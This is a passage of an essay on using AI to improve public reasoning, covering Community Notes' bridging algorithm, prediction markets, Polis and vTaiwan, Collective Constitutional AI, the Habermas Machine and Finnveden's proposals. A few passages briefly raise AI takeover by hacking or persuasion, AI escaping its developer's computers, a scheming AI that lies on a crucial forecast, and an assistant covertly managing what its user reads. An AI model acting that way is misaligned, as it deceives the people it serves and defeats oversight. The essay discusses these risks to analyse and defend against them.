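If someone empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, almost everyone agrees that the thief is the attacker. It is harder to identify an attacker when a post seems misleading, because its author may be lying, honestly mistaken, or eventually proven right. Nielsen added that people who spread misinformation often believe they are helping, and that claims considered misinformation can later become conventional wisdom. Fraud falls between these two cases, and Buterin wanted wallets to warn users about it by default.

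This is why he thought info-defense had to be more collective than cyber-defense. A tool for judging contested claims has to draw on many people's judgement, which a program that checks passwords doesn't need. His two main examples already existed. Twitter had been testing Community Notes since 2021, originally as Birdwatch, and prediction markets are much older. His contribution was to present them as part of the same effort as vaccines and secure computers.

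### How Community Notes works

Volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0, as the explainer *Community Notes by X* describes. Most people rate only a few notes, so a table with a row for every user and a column for every note would be nearly empty. The algorithm looks for a simple formula that predicts the ratings it does have:

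predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is a constant for how high ratings are in general.
- i_u is how generous user u is.
- i_n is how helpful note n seems to people whatever their viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the user and the note, as positive or negative numbers.

The last term is positive when the user and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. It accounts for approval that comes from shared viewpoints, so i_n measures the approval that remains. The algorithm, a form of matrix factorization, adjusts all the values until the predictions fit the ratings well, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier on i_n than on the viewpoints, so the algorithm attributes a note's popularity to shared viewpoints where it can. In the basic version that X published, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 to appear under the post,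 though X has added further checks.

The algorithm is not given labels for who is on the left or the right. Muffett's *Twitter Community Notes* quotes Buterin, who pointed out that the algorithm had found this divide in the ratings by itself and might find a different one in another culture.

In a simplified example, 80 raters on the left have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 on the right have −1. Nobody is unusually generous, so i_u is 0, and μ is 0.2. Note A attacks a right-wing politician, and everyone rates it along party lines. Note B corrects a date, and half the raters in each camp call it "helpful" while the other half call it "somewhat helpful".

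| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating on the left | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average rating on the right | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Viewpoint, f_n | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, i_n | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Appears under the post? | No | Yes |

For Note A, 0.2 + i_n + f_n must equal 1 for left-wing raters and 0.2 + i_n − f_n must equal 0 for right-wing raters, so i_n is 0.3 and f_n is 0.5. For Note B, both camps give 0.75, so f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.55. The real algorithm's penalties would shrink these numbers. A plain average would have put Note A first, because there are more left-wing raters. Adding another thousand of them would raise Note A's average but, in this example, wouldn't change its i_n.

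Bridging-based ranking ranks content by whether people who usually disagree both approve of it. It measures agreement across a divide, not truth. If both camps believed that antibiotics cure flu, a note saying so could pass, and a correct note can fail because one camp won't accept it.

The evidence so far matches this. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, analysed more than a year of Community Notes data and found that people across the political spectrum seemed to trust the notes, including some who had themselves spread misinformation or received corrections. But the notes were often too slow for fast-spreading falsehoods, and they worked poorly on polarising subjects. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) presented the same findings to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and traced the strengths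 and weaknesses to the same features of the design. Requiring opponents to agree makes a note more credible, but agreement takes time and sometimes never comes. If AI policy becomes a partisan issue, notes about it will be hardest to get approved when people most need them.

The system also has to resist manipulation. A group could rate like its opponents until the algorithm counted it among them, then switch to approving its own side's notes. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, complained in a post reproduced by Struct (2025) that governments and "legacy media" were increasingly gaming Community Notes. X publishes the algorithm's code, so outsiders can look for such abuse, though would-be cheats can study it too. This openness was a large part of the appeal for Buterin. Cointelegraph's *Vitalik Buterin calls X's Community Notes an example of 'crypto values'* (2023) reports that he knew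 of nothing in the mainstream world that came closer to crypto values.

In July 2025 X began a pilot that let developers' AI programs write Community Notes, while people's ratings still decided which notes appeared. AI can draft a note within seconds of a post, even one too obscure to interest human writers, so notes should appear faster and cover more posts. Researchers have also used a language model to combine several proposed notes on the same post into one, when none of the originals had enough ratings to appear.

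This division of work is sensible, but it makes the ratings matter even more. A model trained to win approval from both camps might learn to write true, well-sourced notes. It might also learn to write bland ones, or false ones that appeal to assumptions both camps share. Human volunteers could write such notes too, but they don't run thousands of trials to find out which wording scores best. If AI programs write far more notes than people can read carefully, the raters become the bottleneck.

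### Prediction markets and info finance

Suppose a contract on a prediction market pays $1 if a sacked chief executive is back in his job by Friday, and nothing otherwise. If it costs 40 cents, someone who thinks his chances are 60 per cent expects to make 20 cents by buying it. Purchases like this push the price up until few people see a bargain, so the price serves as a rough collective estimate of his chances.

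Buterin's example was a market on Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board had just fired. As new revelations came out every hour, he found the price on Polymarket, a betting site, very helpful for judging how much they mattered. He thought such markets were often flawed, but that confident Twitter influencers were often worse. The flaw he stressed was that few people bet on anything except the biggest events. (Struct's market on the fate of Community Notes had 132 traders and a volume of about $15,000.) He suggested letting AI systems trade in the smaller markets. This was the clearest role for AI in his original account of info-defense.

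A year later, Buterin named the broader idea "information finance." His *From Prediction Markets to Information Finance* (2024), published days after the American presidential election, proposed using markets to produce information for social media, science, news and government. *Info Finance* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes his definition, which is to start with a fact you want to know and then design a market to get that information from the people who trade in it. Anyone can read the resulting forecast without betting.

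According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik posted about prediction markets*, Buterin thought many commentators on election night were tempting their audiences with good news for Kamala Harris while Polymarket gave Donald Trump a 95 per cent chance. He was right about that night, but one correct forecast is weak evidence that prediction markets are reliable. Testing that would require scoring hundreds of prices, as Tetlock's team did with its volunteers' forecasts. Buterin had also long been attached to these markets. He had supported Augur, an earlier one, since 2015, and made $58,000 betting on the 2020 election.

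AI can also turn prediction market prices into news people can follow. *Info Finance has a Future!* (2024), a Marginal Revolution post, describes an automated news video by the writer Packy McCormick. The video used odds from Polymarket and background from two AI services, and an AI copy of McCormick's voice read a script written by ChatGPT. The blogger said he learned something from it.

Polymarket's own attempt, a set of AI-written timelines meant to explain the odds, cited news stories that didn't exist. One described Pete Buttigieg withdrawing from the 2028 presidential race. Columbia Journalism Review sent the Associated Press 353 links it had found across 152 markets, and an AP spokesperson confirmed that none led to an authentic AP story. The prices may have been accurate, but readers who relied on the explanations would have been worse informed than readers who saw only the prices.

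The betting companies also have a reason to spread exciting news, true or not, because it attracts customers. Columbia Journalism Review found dozens of paid partnerships between Polymarket and popular accounts on X. According to Popular Information's *The “truth machine” is lying to you*, Polymarket promoted a graphic claiming that the United States spent $999 billion on NATO, which seems to be the country's whole defense budget. In Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* (2026), a spokesperson for the rival site Kalshi said, when asked about such posts, that the company rarely relied on inaccurate sources and that a few errors in hundreds of posts were very different from inventing news for engagement.

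None of this refutes info finance, since Buterin's argument was about prices. *Mantic Monday*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a more encouraging example. Its author was surprised that markets expected recent developments to do hardly any harm to the AI company Anthropic, and nearly believed it because of the price. But most people learn about these markets from social media posts, which can present an accurate price with a false story.

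### From a list of tools to a defense against AI

In November 2024, d/acc had its own day at Devcon, Ethereum's main conference, where Buterin gave a ten-minute talk (*The d/acc Vision*). The organisers listed "public epistemics" among the day's themes, alongside biological defense and computer security. Buterin closed the day on a panel with the economists Eli Dourado and Robin Hanson (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado 2024, *d/acc closing panel*). Hanson had devised futarchy, a form of government in which prediction markets help choose policies.

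In a follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) tied info-defense much more closely to existential risk. He considered how an AI might take over the world. It might hack our computers, which calls for cyber-defense, or create a plague, which calls for biological defense. It might also convince people to trust it or to distrust one another, which info-defense is meant to prevent.

The new purpose is more demanding than the old one. Community Notes was built to correct public posts written by people. The AI companion that Barnes described in 2021 would influence its user in private for hours a day, with no one from another political camp there to rate what it said.

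The follow-up also describes a more ambitious use of AI called deep funding, a scheme for dividing money among open-source projects. Asking people how much a project is worth to humanity works badly. In a study Buterin cites, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Deep funding asks jurors easier questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to project C, and by how much. Each juror answers only a small random sample of these questions and can think for a long time about each one. Anyone can submit an AI model to answer the rest, and the scheme combines the models in the mixture that best fits the jurors' answers.

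This approach is interesting for AI for epistemics because it addresses questions that have no ground truth. Careful human judgement is scarce, and the AI models extend it to thousands of cases. Competition makes it hard for a developer to introduce a bias that the jurors don't share. But if most jurors share a bias, it will pass into the results, and the models that copy it will receive the most weight.

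Nielsen pointed out that safety is often a public good, so markets supply too little of it because much of the benefit goes to people who never paid. He thought the makers of COVID-19 vaccines had captured almost none of the value they created, and he couldn't see how d/acc would change this. Buterin's answer includes grants and schemes like deep funding. Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, also created a def/acc programme for founders of defensive businesses. 80,000 Hours advertised the programme in its 2024 interview with Buterin. Such a programme might work well for a company selling fraud protection to banks, but it's harder to see who would buy a tool that helps the public notice it is being misled about AI.

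Buterin's public messages in January 2026 were mostly about Ethereum. Roberts (2026) reports his New Year's wish for it to become central infrastructure for "a more free and open internet". Two weeks later, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Advocates a Return to Ethereum’s Core Values* (2026), he promised that users would again find it easy to verify the blockchain on their own computers. As in his praise of Community Notes, he wants people to be able to check things for themselves, but these messages add little to the theory of info-defense. Others have carried on the wider programme, and *The d/acc Market Map* (2026), published that February, surveys defensive systems already in use.

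### When the first mistake is fatal

Buterin wrote in 2023 that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem and the next version fixes it, as with smog and ozone depletion, which did harm for decades while people worked on solutions. Extinction can't be fixed later because, as Bostrom had pointed out, there is no second try.

Some of Buterin's defenses can work before the first disaster. Air filters, for example, would slow a new virus before anyone had identified it. Community Notes can only respond to existing posts. Prediction markets can forecast future events, but they are poorly suited to forecasting human extinction because nobody could collect on a correct bet. They would do better at forecasting warning signs, such as whether an AI system will break out of its developer's computers this year.

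Nielsen had a deeper worry about "recipes for ruin", technologies that would be easy to make and could destroy civilisation, and that people haven't built only because they don't know how. He thought that if any exist, the only sensible protection might be to avoid discovering them. Tools for separating truth from falsehood don't protect against a recipe that works, and could even help people tell it from the fakes.

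Buterin found another version of the objection the most compelling. AI safety researchers told him that his plan might work over half a century, but that superintelligence could be six years away, so people also had to slow the dangerous work down. In 2025 he first proposed legal liability for harm caused by AI, which might fall on users, the companies that build or deploy the systems, or even the owners of equipment that an AI had hacked. If that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. For instance, industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week.

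He admitted that both were stopgaps, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. Still, they were a large concession. He had begun with the half of Bostrom's idea that calls for speeding up some technologies, and now he accepted some of the half that calls for slowing others. The chips would also give three organisations a veto over the world's AI, which is hard to reconcile with his dislike of central control, although the organisations could only stop everyone at once. They would need good information to decide when the danger was great enough to do so.

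### Manipulation and ordinary persuasion

Wei Dai sympathised with d/acc but worried that AI might favour the attacker in manipulation. Developers can measure how often an AI changes people's minds and train it to do better. But to train an AI to protect people, they need to tell manipulation from fair argument, and they have no agreed measure of that. The same moving speech about a sick child might be an honest appeal or a trick.

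Community Notes partly avoids this problem because raters decide only whether added context is helpful, not whether the author was manipulating anyone. The post stays up, so a mistaken note does less damage than a mistaken deletion would. But someone can mislead readers by selecting only certain true facts, which leaves little for a note to correct, and an AI that talks to people privately can select different facts for each of them.

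### Markets that reward harm

People who can profit from predicting an event may also be able to cause it. Soon after the prediction market Augur opened, users created markets on whether famous people would be killed. BreakerMag's *The Hype, the Horror, and the Letdown of Prediction Market Augur* reports that the foundation that developed Augur said it could not censor or remove them. Their creators may only have wanted attention, but in principle an assassin could profit from a large enough market.

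Lesser versions have appeared since. Shortly before the American operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, someone bet $32,000 on his removal and reportedly won more than $400,000. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten feared that such sums could tempt officials to change the advice they give. Santa Clara University notes that bettors have also pressed journalists to confirm or deny events, which would corrupt the information the market is supposed to provide.

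A rich group could also bet to move the price, perhaps to make a candidate look stronger. Buterin listed this among the objections to futarchy on the Ethereum Foundation blog (2014). The usual reply is that the group would lose money to better-informed traders, who are attracted by the chance of an easy profit. This correction works in large, closely watched markets, but less well in the small, specialised ones that info finance would need, unless AI traders become good enough to correct manipulated prices there.

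Operators can limit the harm by refusing contracts on deaths, banning insiders and capping bets, but somebody must have the power to enforce each of these rules. An American regulator oversees Kalshi, while Polymarket's most active exchange operates outside American oversight. Augur's foundation couldn't remove the assassination markets because its developers had deliberately built a system that nobody controlled. Buterin values much the same property in his other defenses.

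## Digital democracy and collective-intelligence projects

Taiwanese activists and officials were looking for agreement between opposing camps six years before Twitter began testing Community Notes. In 2014, protesters in the Sunflower Movement occupied Taiwan's parliament for three weeks over a trade agreement with China. Audrey Tang, a programmer who supported the protesters, recalls in a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs that about 20 civic groups had agreed on a set of demands by the end. The government hired Tang as an adviser later that year. The government also asked g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, to create a way to consult the whole country, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*.

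vTaiwan combines online discussion with in-person meetings. Staff from the responsible agencies have to take part, though the results don't bind Taiwan's government. Much of the online discussion happens on Polis, an open-source tool for finding where a large group agrees.

### How Polis finds agreement

People on Polis vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to one another. Tang said in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* that without a reply button "people stop wasting time on the divisive statements".

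The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Polis uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most and plots everyone on a map with those directions as axes, so that people who vote alike are close together. It then sorts them into k groups with k-means clustering. The algorithm places k centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. In an interview on archive.tw (2018), Tang said that k can range from one to five and that Polis recalculates it with every new vote.

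To find statements that appeal across groups, Polis can multiply the groups' rates of agreement. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, give the formula for this "group-aware consensus" on a statement s, where g stands for each group in turn:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s)

Like Community Notes, Polis rewards agreement between people with different views. Suppose one group has 65 members and the other 35. If 95 per cent of the larger group and half of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 79 per cent of all participants agree with it, but it scores 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. A statement with 78 per cent support in each group has slightly less support overall but scores 0.61.

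### The Uber case

vTaiwan's first test, in 2015, was Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers in private cars. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports that 3,000 people took part in a four-week Polis survey. On the survey's page, *UberX 自用車載客*, the organisers asked people to begin each statement with "I feel". They explained that they were looking for different groups and the opinions those groups shared, rather than counting participants.

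In vTaiwan's discussion of Uber, four groups of participants soon merged into two. Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* reports that one of the two, with 45 per cent of participants, wanted Taipei to cancel the registration of Uber's Taiwanese company. As people wrote more nuanced statements, some won support from nearly everyone. *We dream of a consensus-based politics* (2019) quotes one with 95 per cent support, which called on the government to push the taxi industry to match Uber's quality.

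These points set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting that August. Tang's list of the ratified points, on archive.tw, includes legalising private cars booked through an app and letting only yellow taxis pick people up on the street. The group also wanted the government to support similar apps run by cooperatives in underserved areas, but couldn't agree whether it should fund the technology or offer tax breaks.

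MIT Technology Review counts this among the platform's early successes. The platform gave officials a proposal that both camps could accept, but the conflict with Uber continued. Uber suspended its Taiwanese service in February 2017 after the government raised its fines, returned two months later with licensed rental cars, and faced new restrictions in 2019.

*Sorting a Public?*, a study of the Uber discussion, found that Polis's algorithm had sorted people into supporters and opponents of Uber even though their comments were more nuanced. Polis groups people by their votes and ignores what the statements mean. Language models can work with the text itself, so they appealed to people who wanted to improve on Polis.

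### Asking the public how AI should behave

By 2023 the same methods had reached the AI companies. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), founded by Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, began running "alignment assemblies", in which members of the public deliberate about AI. It held one with OpenAI about which AI risks the public most wanted addressed. OpenAI also offered ten grants of $100,000 that year for experiments in "democratic inputs", meaning ways for the public to help decide what rules AI systems should follow. One funded team drafted chatbot policies using public dialogue and AI summaries. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a later attempt to combine public opinion with expert knowledge, cites that team's work.

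CIP and Anthropic went further and trained a model on the public's answers. Anthropic already used a "constitution", a written list of principles, to train its Claude models. For Collective Constitutional AI, announced in October 2023, Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training on principles couldn't meet, which left 275 statements.

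Polis found two groups. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and took the highest-ranked ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public had in effect asked for something close to truthful AI, but the researchers had no direct way to measure how well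 either model followed its principles.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Scoring each statement by multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gives some protection against this. The lowest score to make the list was 0.723, and since neither rate can exceed 1, every statement on it had the support of at least 72 per cent of each group. But this doesn't help a small minority whose members are spread across the two groups, because Polis doesn't treat them as a separate group. The public also had no say over what the model should do when two principles conflict.

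Anthropic took a principle on disability rights from the experiment when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, but it didn't replace its constitution with the public one.

The fullest statement of the movement's philosophy is *Plurality* (2024), a free book by the economist Glen Weyl, Audrey Tang and many others. They see differences between people as a source of progress as well as conflict, and want technology that helps people cooperate without becoming more alike. They reject what they call synthetic technocracy, the idea that AI will create abundance and experts will manage it. Some longtermist hopes for wise AI advisers could be criticized on the same grounds.

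### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind gave AI a much larger part in the deliberation itself. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator that hears from each person in private and then proposes a statement for the whole group. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people debating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works like this:

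1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. An algorithm treats the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several candidates.
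5. The participants rank the candidates and write critiques of the one that comes first.
6. The machine drafts and selects new statements in the light of the critiques, and the participants rank these too. Finally, they choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The simulated election uses the Schulze method, under which a draft wins if it would beat every other draft head to head. Three people out of five could therefore outvote the other two in every pairing, whereas group-aware consensus would give such a draft a lower score. The critiques give the minority another chance to influence the statement. Tessler and colleagues estimated that minority opinions carried 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements, equal to minorities' average share of the groups, and 36 per cent in the revised statements. Participants preferred the revised statements about two-thirds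 of the time.

The study involved 5,734 people in the UK, but the comparison with human mediators used only 439 of them, in 75 groups. One randomly chosen member of each group acted as the mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56 per cent of the time. Neither statement had gone through a round of critiques. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and the study didn't test professional mediators. The machine's speed may matter more, since it took seconds and people took several minutes.

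Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20 and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points. Since one person joining the majority raises a group's score by 40, this is roughly equivalent to one extra person doing so in every fifth discussion. In the first set of groups, the share in full agreement rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

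Views did not converge among people who only read one another's opinions, without a mediator. But they also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from this style of mediation, whether a human or an AI does it.

The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that political bias in the machine's statements explained the shifts. But participants spent only about 15 minutes on each question and heard no expert testimony, so the results don't show whether they became better informed. The machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge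 that it may write an ill-informed statement if participants' opinions are ill-informed.

### Criticism and later experiments

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández criticizes the designers' view of what deliberation is for. He argues that they overvalue agreement, keep participants apart and leave them little to do but supply opinions and rate the results. A language model even wrote the questions, although the researchers vetted them. He also suspects that Google benefits from showing the public a reassuring use of AI. That is a fair reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the results.

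*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's related objection that Habermas himself never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their continuing disagreement. They accept that private mediation gives people little chance to build relationships with those they disagree with.

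Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest large test is *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), from a different team at Google DeepMind. It asked 879 people, in groups of three, to discuss how to divide real donations between charities. An AI facilitator joined their five-minute live chats but didn't significantly increase agreement. Participants still preferred having it, mostly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive, although their contributions were no more equal. The facilitator also shifted some charities' share of the donations by up to 5.5 percentage points.

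Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitator was influencing their decisions. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that users will notice when an AI tool is influencing them. The result doesn't contradict the Habermas Machine study, which gave people more time and asked them to judge finished statements.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a facilitator trained to judge when to speak. On a task where groups had to choose a single charity, it spoke 28 per cent less often than the facilitator it was tested against, and five in six groups still reached a unanimous choice. In a negotiation task, about 90 per cent of groups reached a deal with either facilitator. But in 23 per cent of the deals made with the trained facilitator, and 15 per cent of those made with the other, the shares people claimed did not add up to the money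 available. The difference between the facilitators could be due to chance.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious deployment, a public website where AI agents interview their users and then deliberate in their place. Users can correct what an agent has said for them, and a weekly email points them to the statement most likely to misrepresent them. By the time of the paper, the site had hosted 140 deliberations among 159 agents.

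The agents tended to sound alike. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions based on an interview about the topic were more varied, though there were only 33. The researchers suspect that the model's own assumptions were displacing the information it had about its users. If so, a website built to represent many people's views could mostly reflect one language model's assumptions.

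### Legitimacy and accuracy

Digital democrats mainly want decisions that the people affected will accept as fair, in a society where they can go on disagreeing. Finnveden and Forethought mainly want people to have beliefs accurate enough to avoid a catastrophe. Each side has reason to care about the other's goal, because a treaty on AI may not last if citizens consider it illegitimate, and a fair process can still end in disaster if everyone in it is misinformed.

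The goals of consensus and accuracy conflict when groups disagree about a true claim. Suppose 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another believe a warning that a new AI system is dangerous. The warning's group-aware consensus score is 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1), whether or not it is true. A forecasting tournament would eventually reward whichever group was right.

The designers of the Habermas Machine put fair treatment of opinions ahead of checking their substance. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) consider addressing substance too, by having AI brief people before they deliberate or help them challenge one another's factual claims with sourced notes. They warn that such help could become a way of "cooking the books" if it silenced minority views. These uses of AI are close to AI for epistemics and raise the question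 of who decides what is true.

Tessler and colleagues also borrow from AI safety research. If a machine summarises 1,000 opinions, nobody can easily check whether it has invented some of them. This is an example of what safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks too large or too hard for people to check directly. One of their solutions is to break the task into smaller parts. Tessler and colleagues imagine 100 tables of ten residents, with one statement from each table. The machine would combine the statements from ten tables at a time, then combine the ten results. Residents could check what happened to their views at each stage.

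Habermolt is the clearest shared project. Michiel Bakker, who co-led the work on the Habermas Machine, co-authored it with researchers from AI Safety South Africa and the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation began with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grant-maker concerned with future generations, so some longtermist money has reached this work, at least indirectly.

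A few people also connect the two communities. Christopher Summerfield, a senior author of the Habermas Machine study, was a research director at the UK's AI safety institute when the study appeared, according to prog.world's *Artificial intelligence tool helps people with opposing views find common ground*. Buterin and Weyl worked together on ways of funding public goods years before d/acc or *Plurality*. Rationalists have taken an interest too. *Habermas Machine*, a LessWrong post, summarizes the study, and some of the fellows funded to work on AI for epistemics have chosen deliberation projects.

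The earlier work seems to have developed in parallel with work on AI safety. Huang and colleagues wanted a wider public to have a say in how chatbots behave, partly because people harmed by biased systems are well placed to recognise the harm. vTaiwan's founders were responding to a protest movement, and they modelled the project on RegulationRoom, a Cornell University project for public participation in rule-making. They worked on taxi regulation in the same years that CFAR ran workshops for people worried about AI, but there is no sign that either group borrowed from the other.

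## The naming of the field in 2024

By the end of 2023, people had proposed truthfulness standards for chatbots, better forecasting for governments, info-defense and AI mediators, but few treated these as one subject. Eight months later, the subject had a name, a list of projects and some criteria for choosing among them. Most of this came from two articles by Lukas Finnveden, a blog post by Benjamin Todd and a long interview with Carl Shulman.

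Much of the thinking goes back to Shulman. Finnveden thanked him especially for many of the ideas in the first article and credited him again in the second. Todd wrote that Shulman had "first suggested" the idea behind his post. These writers therefore agree largely because they drew on the same person's ideas, and their agreement shouldn't count as several independent judgements.

Finnveden called his January list simply "Epistemics". Todd used the phrase "AI for epistemics" in a title that spring, and in August Finnveden put it in quotation marks in a title of his own, which suggests the term was already in use.

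### Six ways AI could change beliefs

Finnveden, who had co-written the 2021 paper on truthful AI, published the January list as part of a series. The series covered projects for a world in which transformative AI arrives within about ten years, but excluded solving alignment and preventing engineered pandemics.

He thought AI could improve people's beliefs in three ways. First, it could be easier to trust than a human investigator. A town that suspects a factory of poisoning its water has to wonder who pays the experts, but people might be able to establish that an AI system is trying to find and report the truth, though he noted that in some cases this will take significant progress on alignment. Second, AI could make thorough investigation much easier. Most people accept that smoking causes cancer because the evidence is overwhelming, and AI might gather that much evidence about whether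 a particular school reform works. Third, a good record of predicting events it has never read about would suggest that an AI system is honest and its methods are sound.

The last inference is weaker for an AI that hides its aims until it can act on them. Such a system could forecast honestly on thousands of routine questions and lie about the one that matters. Finnveden recognised this in August and proposed experiments in which some people try to make AI advice as subtly misleading as possible while others try to notice. If the second group failed, he would assume that a scheming AI could fool them too.

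The January list also has three ways in which AI could make beliefs worse:

- **Persuasion.** An AI system that has discussed a tax with ten million voters will know far more than any campaigner about which arguments work on whom. People's beliefs might then depend less on the truth and more on what the system's owners want.
- **Lock-in.** People may ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible. A slaveholder in 1800 with such an assistant might never have heard a good argument for abolition.
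- **Weaker incentives.** An investor who relies on horoscopes will probably lose money and influence. If AI makes all the investments, the investor can keep both the horoscopes and the fortune. Finnveden didn't know how much this pressure had improved people's thinking in the past, but couldn't rule out that it had been important.

Shulman discussed lock-in at length in his 80,000 Hours interview. He doubted that many people would buy a service that openly promised to lie to them, and noted that even the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* had a name meaning "truth". But a believer, he said, might ask an assistant for help in keeping good religious values. The assistant could then arrange what they read and whom they met, and discourage them from thinking about how it did so.

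Shulman also worried that a regime could score its officials for loyalty and use AI to raise the scores, until its own propaganda had driven its future leaders half mad. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible, and such scoring might have stopped him. Shulman suggested warning authoritarian leaders that they could delude themselves by accident. He also suggested refusing to supply oppressive regimes with powerful models, though he acknowledged that freely available models would make this less effective. His best guess was still that AI would greatly improve people's understanding overall.

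### Why not wait for better AI?

Finnveden argued against delaying the work even if AI will eventually be good at all this, partly because people need good advice early, for decisions about AI itself. He also argued from path dependence, the tendency of early choices to shape later ones, and gave three reasons to expect it.

Bad judgement may not correct itself. Someone with decent judgement can compare a poor AI adviser with another and switch. But if the poor adviser has taught them to judge advice by how confident it sounds, they will probably keep using that adviser.

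Another is reputation, which takes years to build. Finnveden's models were GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many people trust because it publishes its reasoning in detail, and the Congressional Budget Office, which the United States set up in the 1970s so that Congress would rely less on the executive branch's figures. He cited a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed that the budget office's forecasts had been credible and none disagreed. He suggested a similar non-partisan agency that would use AI to advise on policy. If it started early, it would have a track record before the most important decisions. But a mediocre agency that started early would gain the same advantage, a danger that Forethought later called trust lock-in.

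The veil of ignorance is the most original of the three. People may accept a method more readily before they know what results it will give. For example, two parties who disagree about whether immigration lowers wages might both agree to give weight to any AI system that passes certain accuracy tests, because each expects to be proved right. Once the system has answered, the party it contradicts has a reason to attack the tests.

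This argument depends on the parties keeping their word, and a party that promised to trust a method can later claim to have found a flaw in it. The parties also have to agree before they know which side the method will favor. Finnveden noted in August that people may distrust a new method from the start if it resembles one that has contradicted them before. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid "woke" AI in 2025, his government evidently thought it already knew which side many models' answers favored. The argument may still work for questions that have no party line yet, such as how to treat digital minds.

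### A startup and its business model

In *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, Benjamin Todd (2024), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, recommended the proposal to entrepreneurs. He reasoned that people who expect rapid progress should build something that improves as AI does, so that their ability to help grows as events speed up.

A company could start by selling forecasts to investors, then use the income and credibility to prepare for what he called "an AI crunch moment". It might offer political leaders a free version. Leaders who already used it for ordinary questions would then have it available when they suddenly faced a huge decision about AI regulation.

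Todd listed five existing projects, including Philip Tetlock's laboratory and Elicit, and admitted that he had no fleshed-out proposal. He warned founders that the next generation of models could make their product obsolete. He also worried that founders might accidentally advance the most powerful AI, and thought it less risky to work out when existing models are telling the truth than to develop new models optimised for forecasting.

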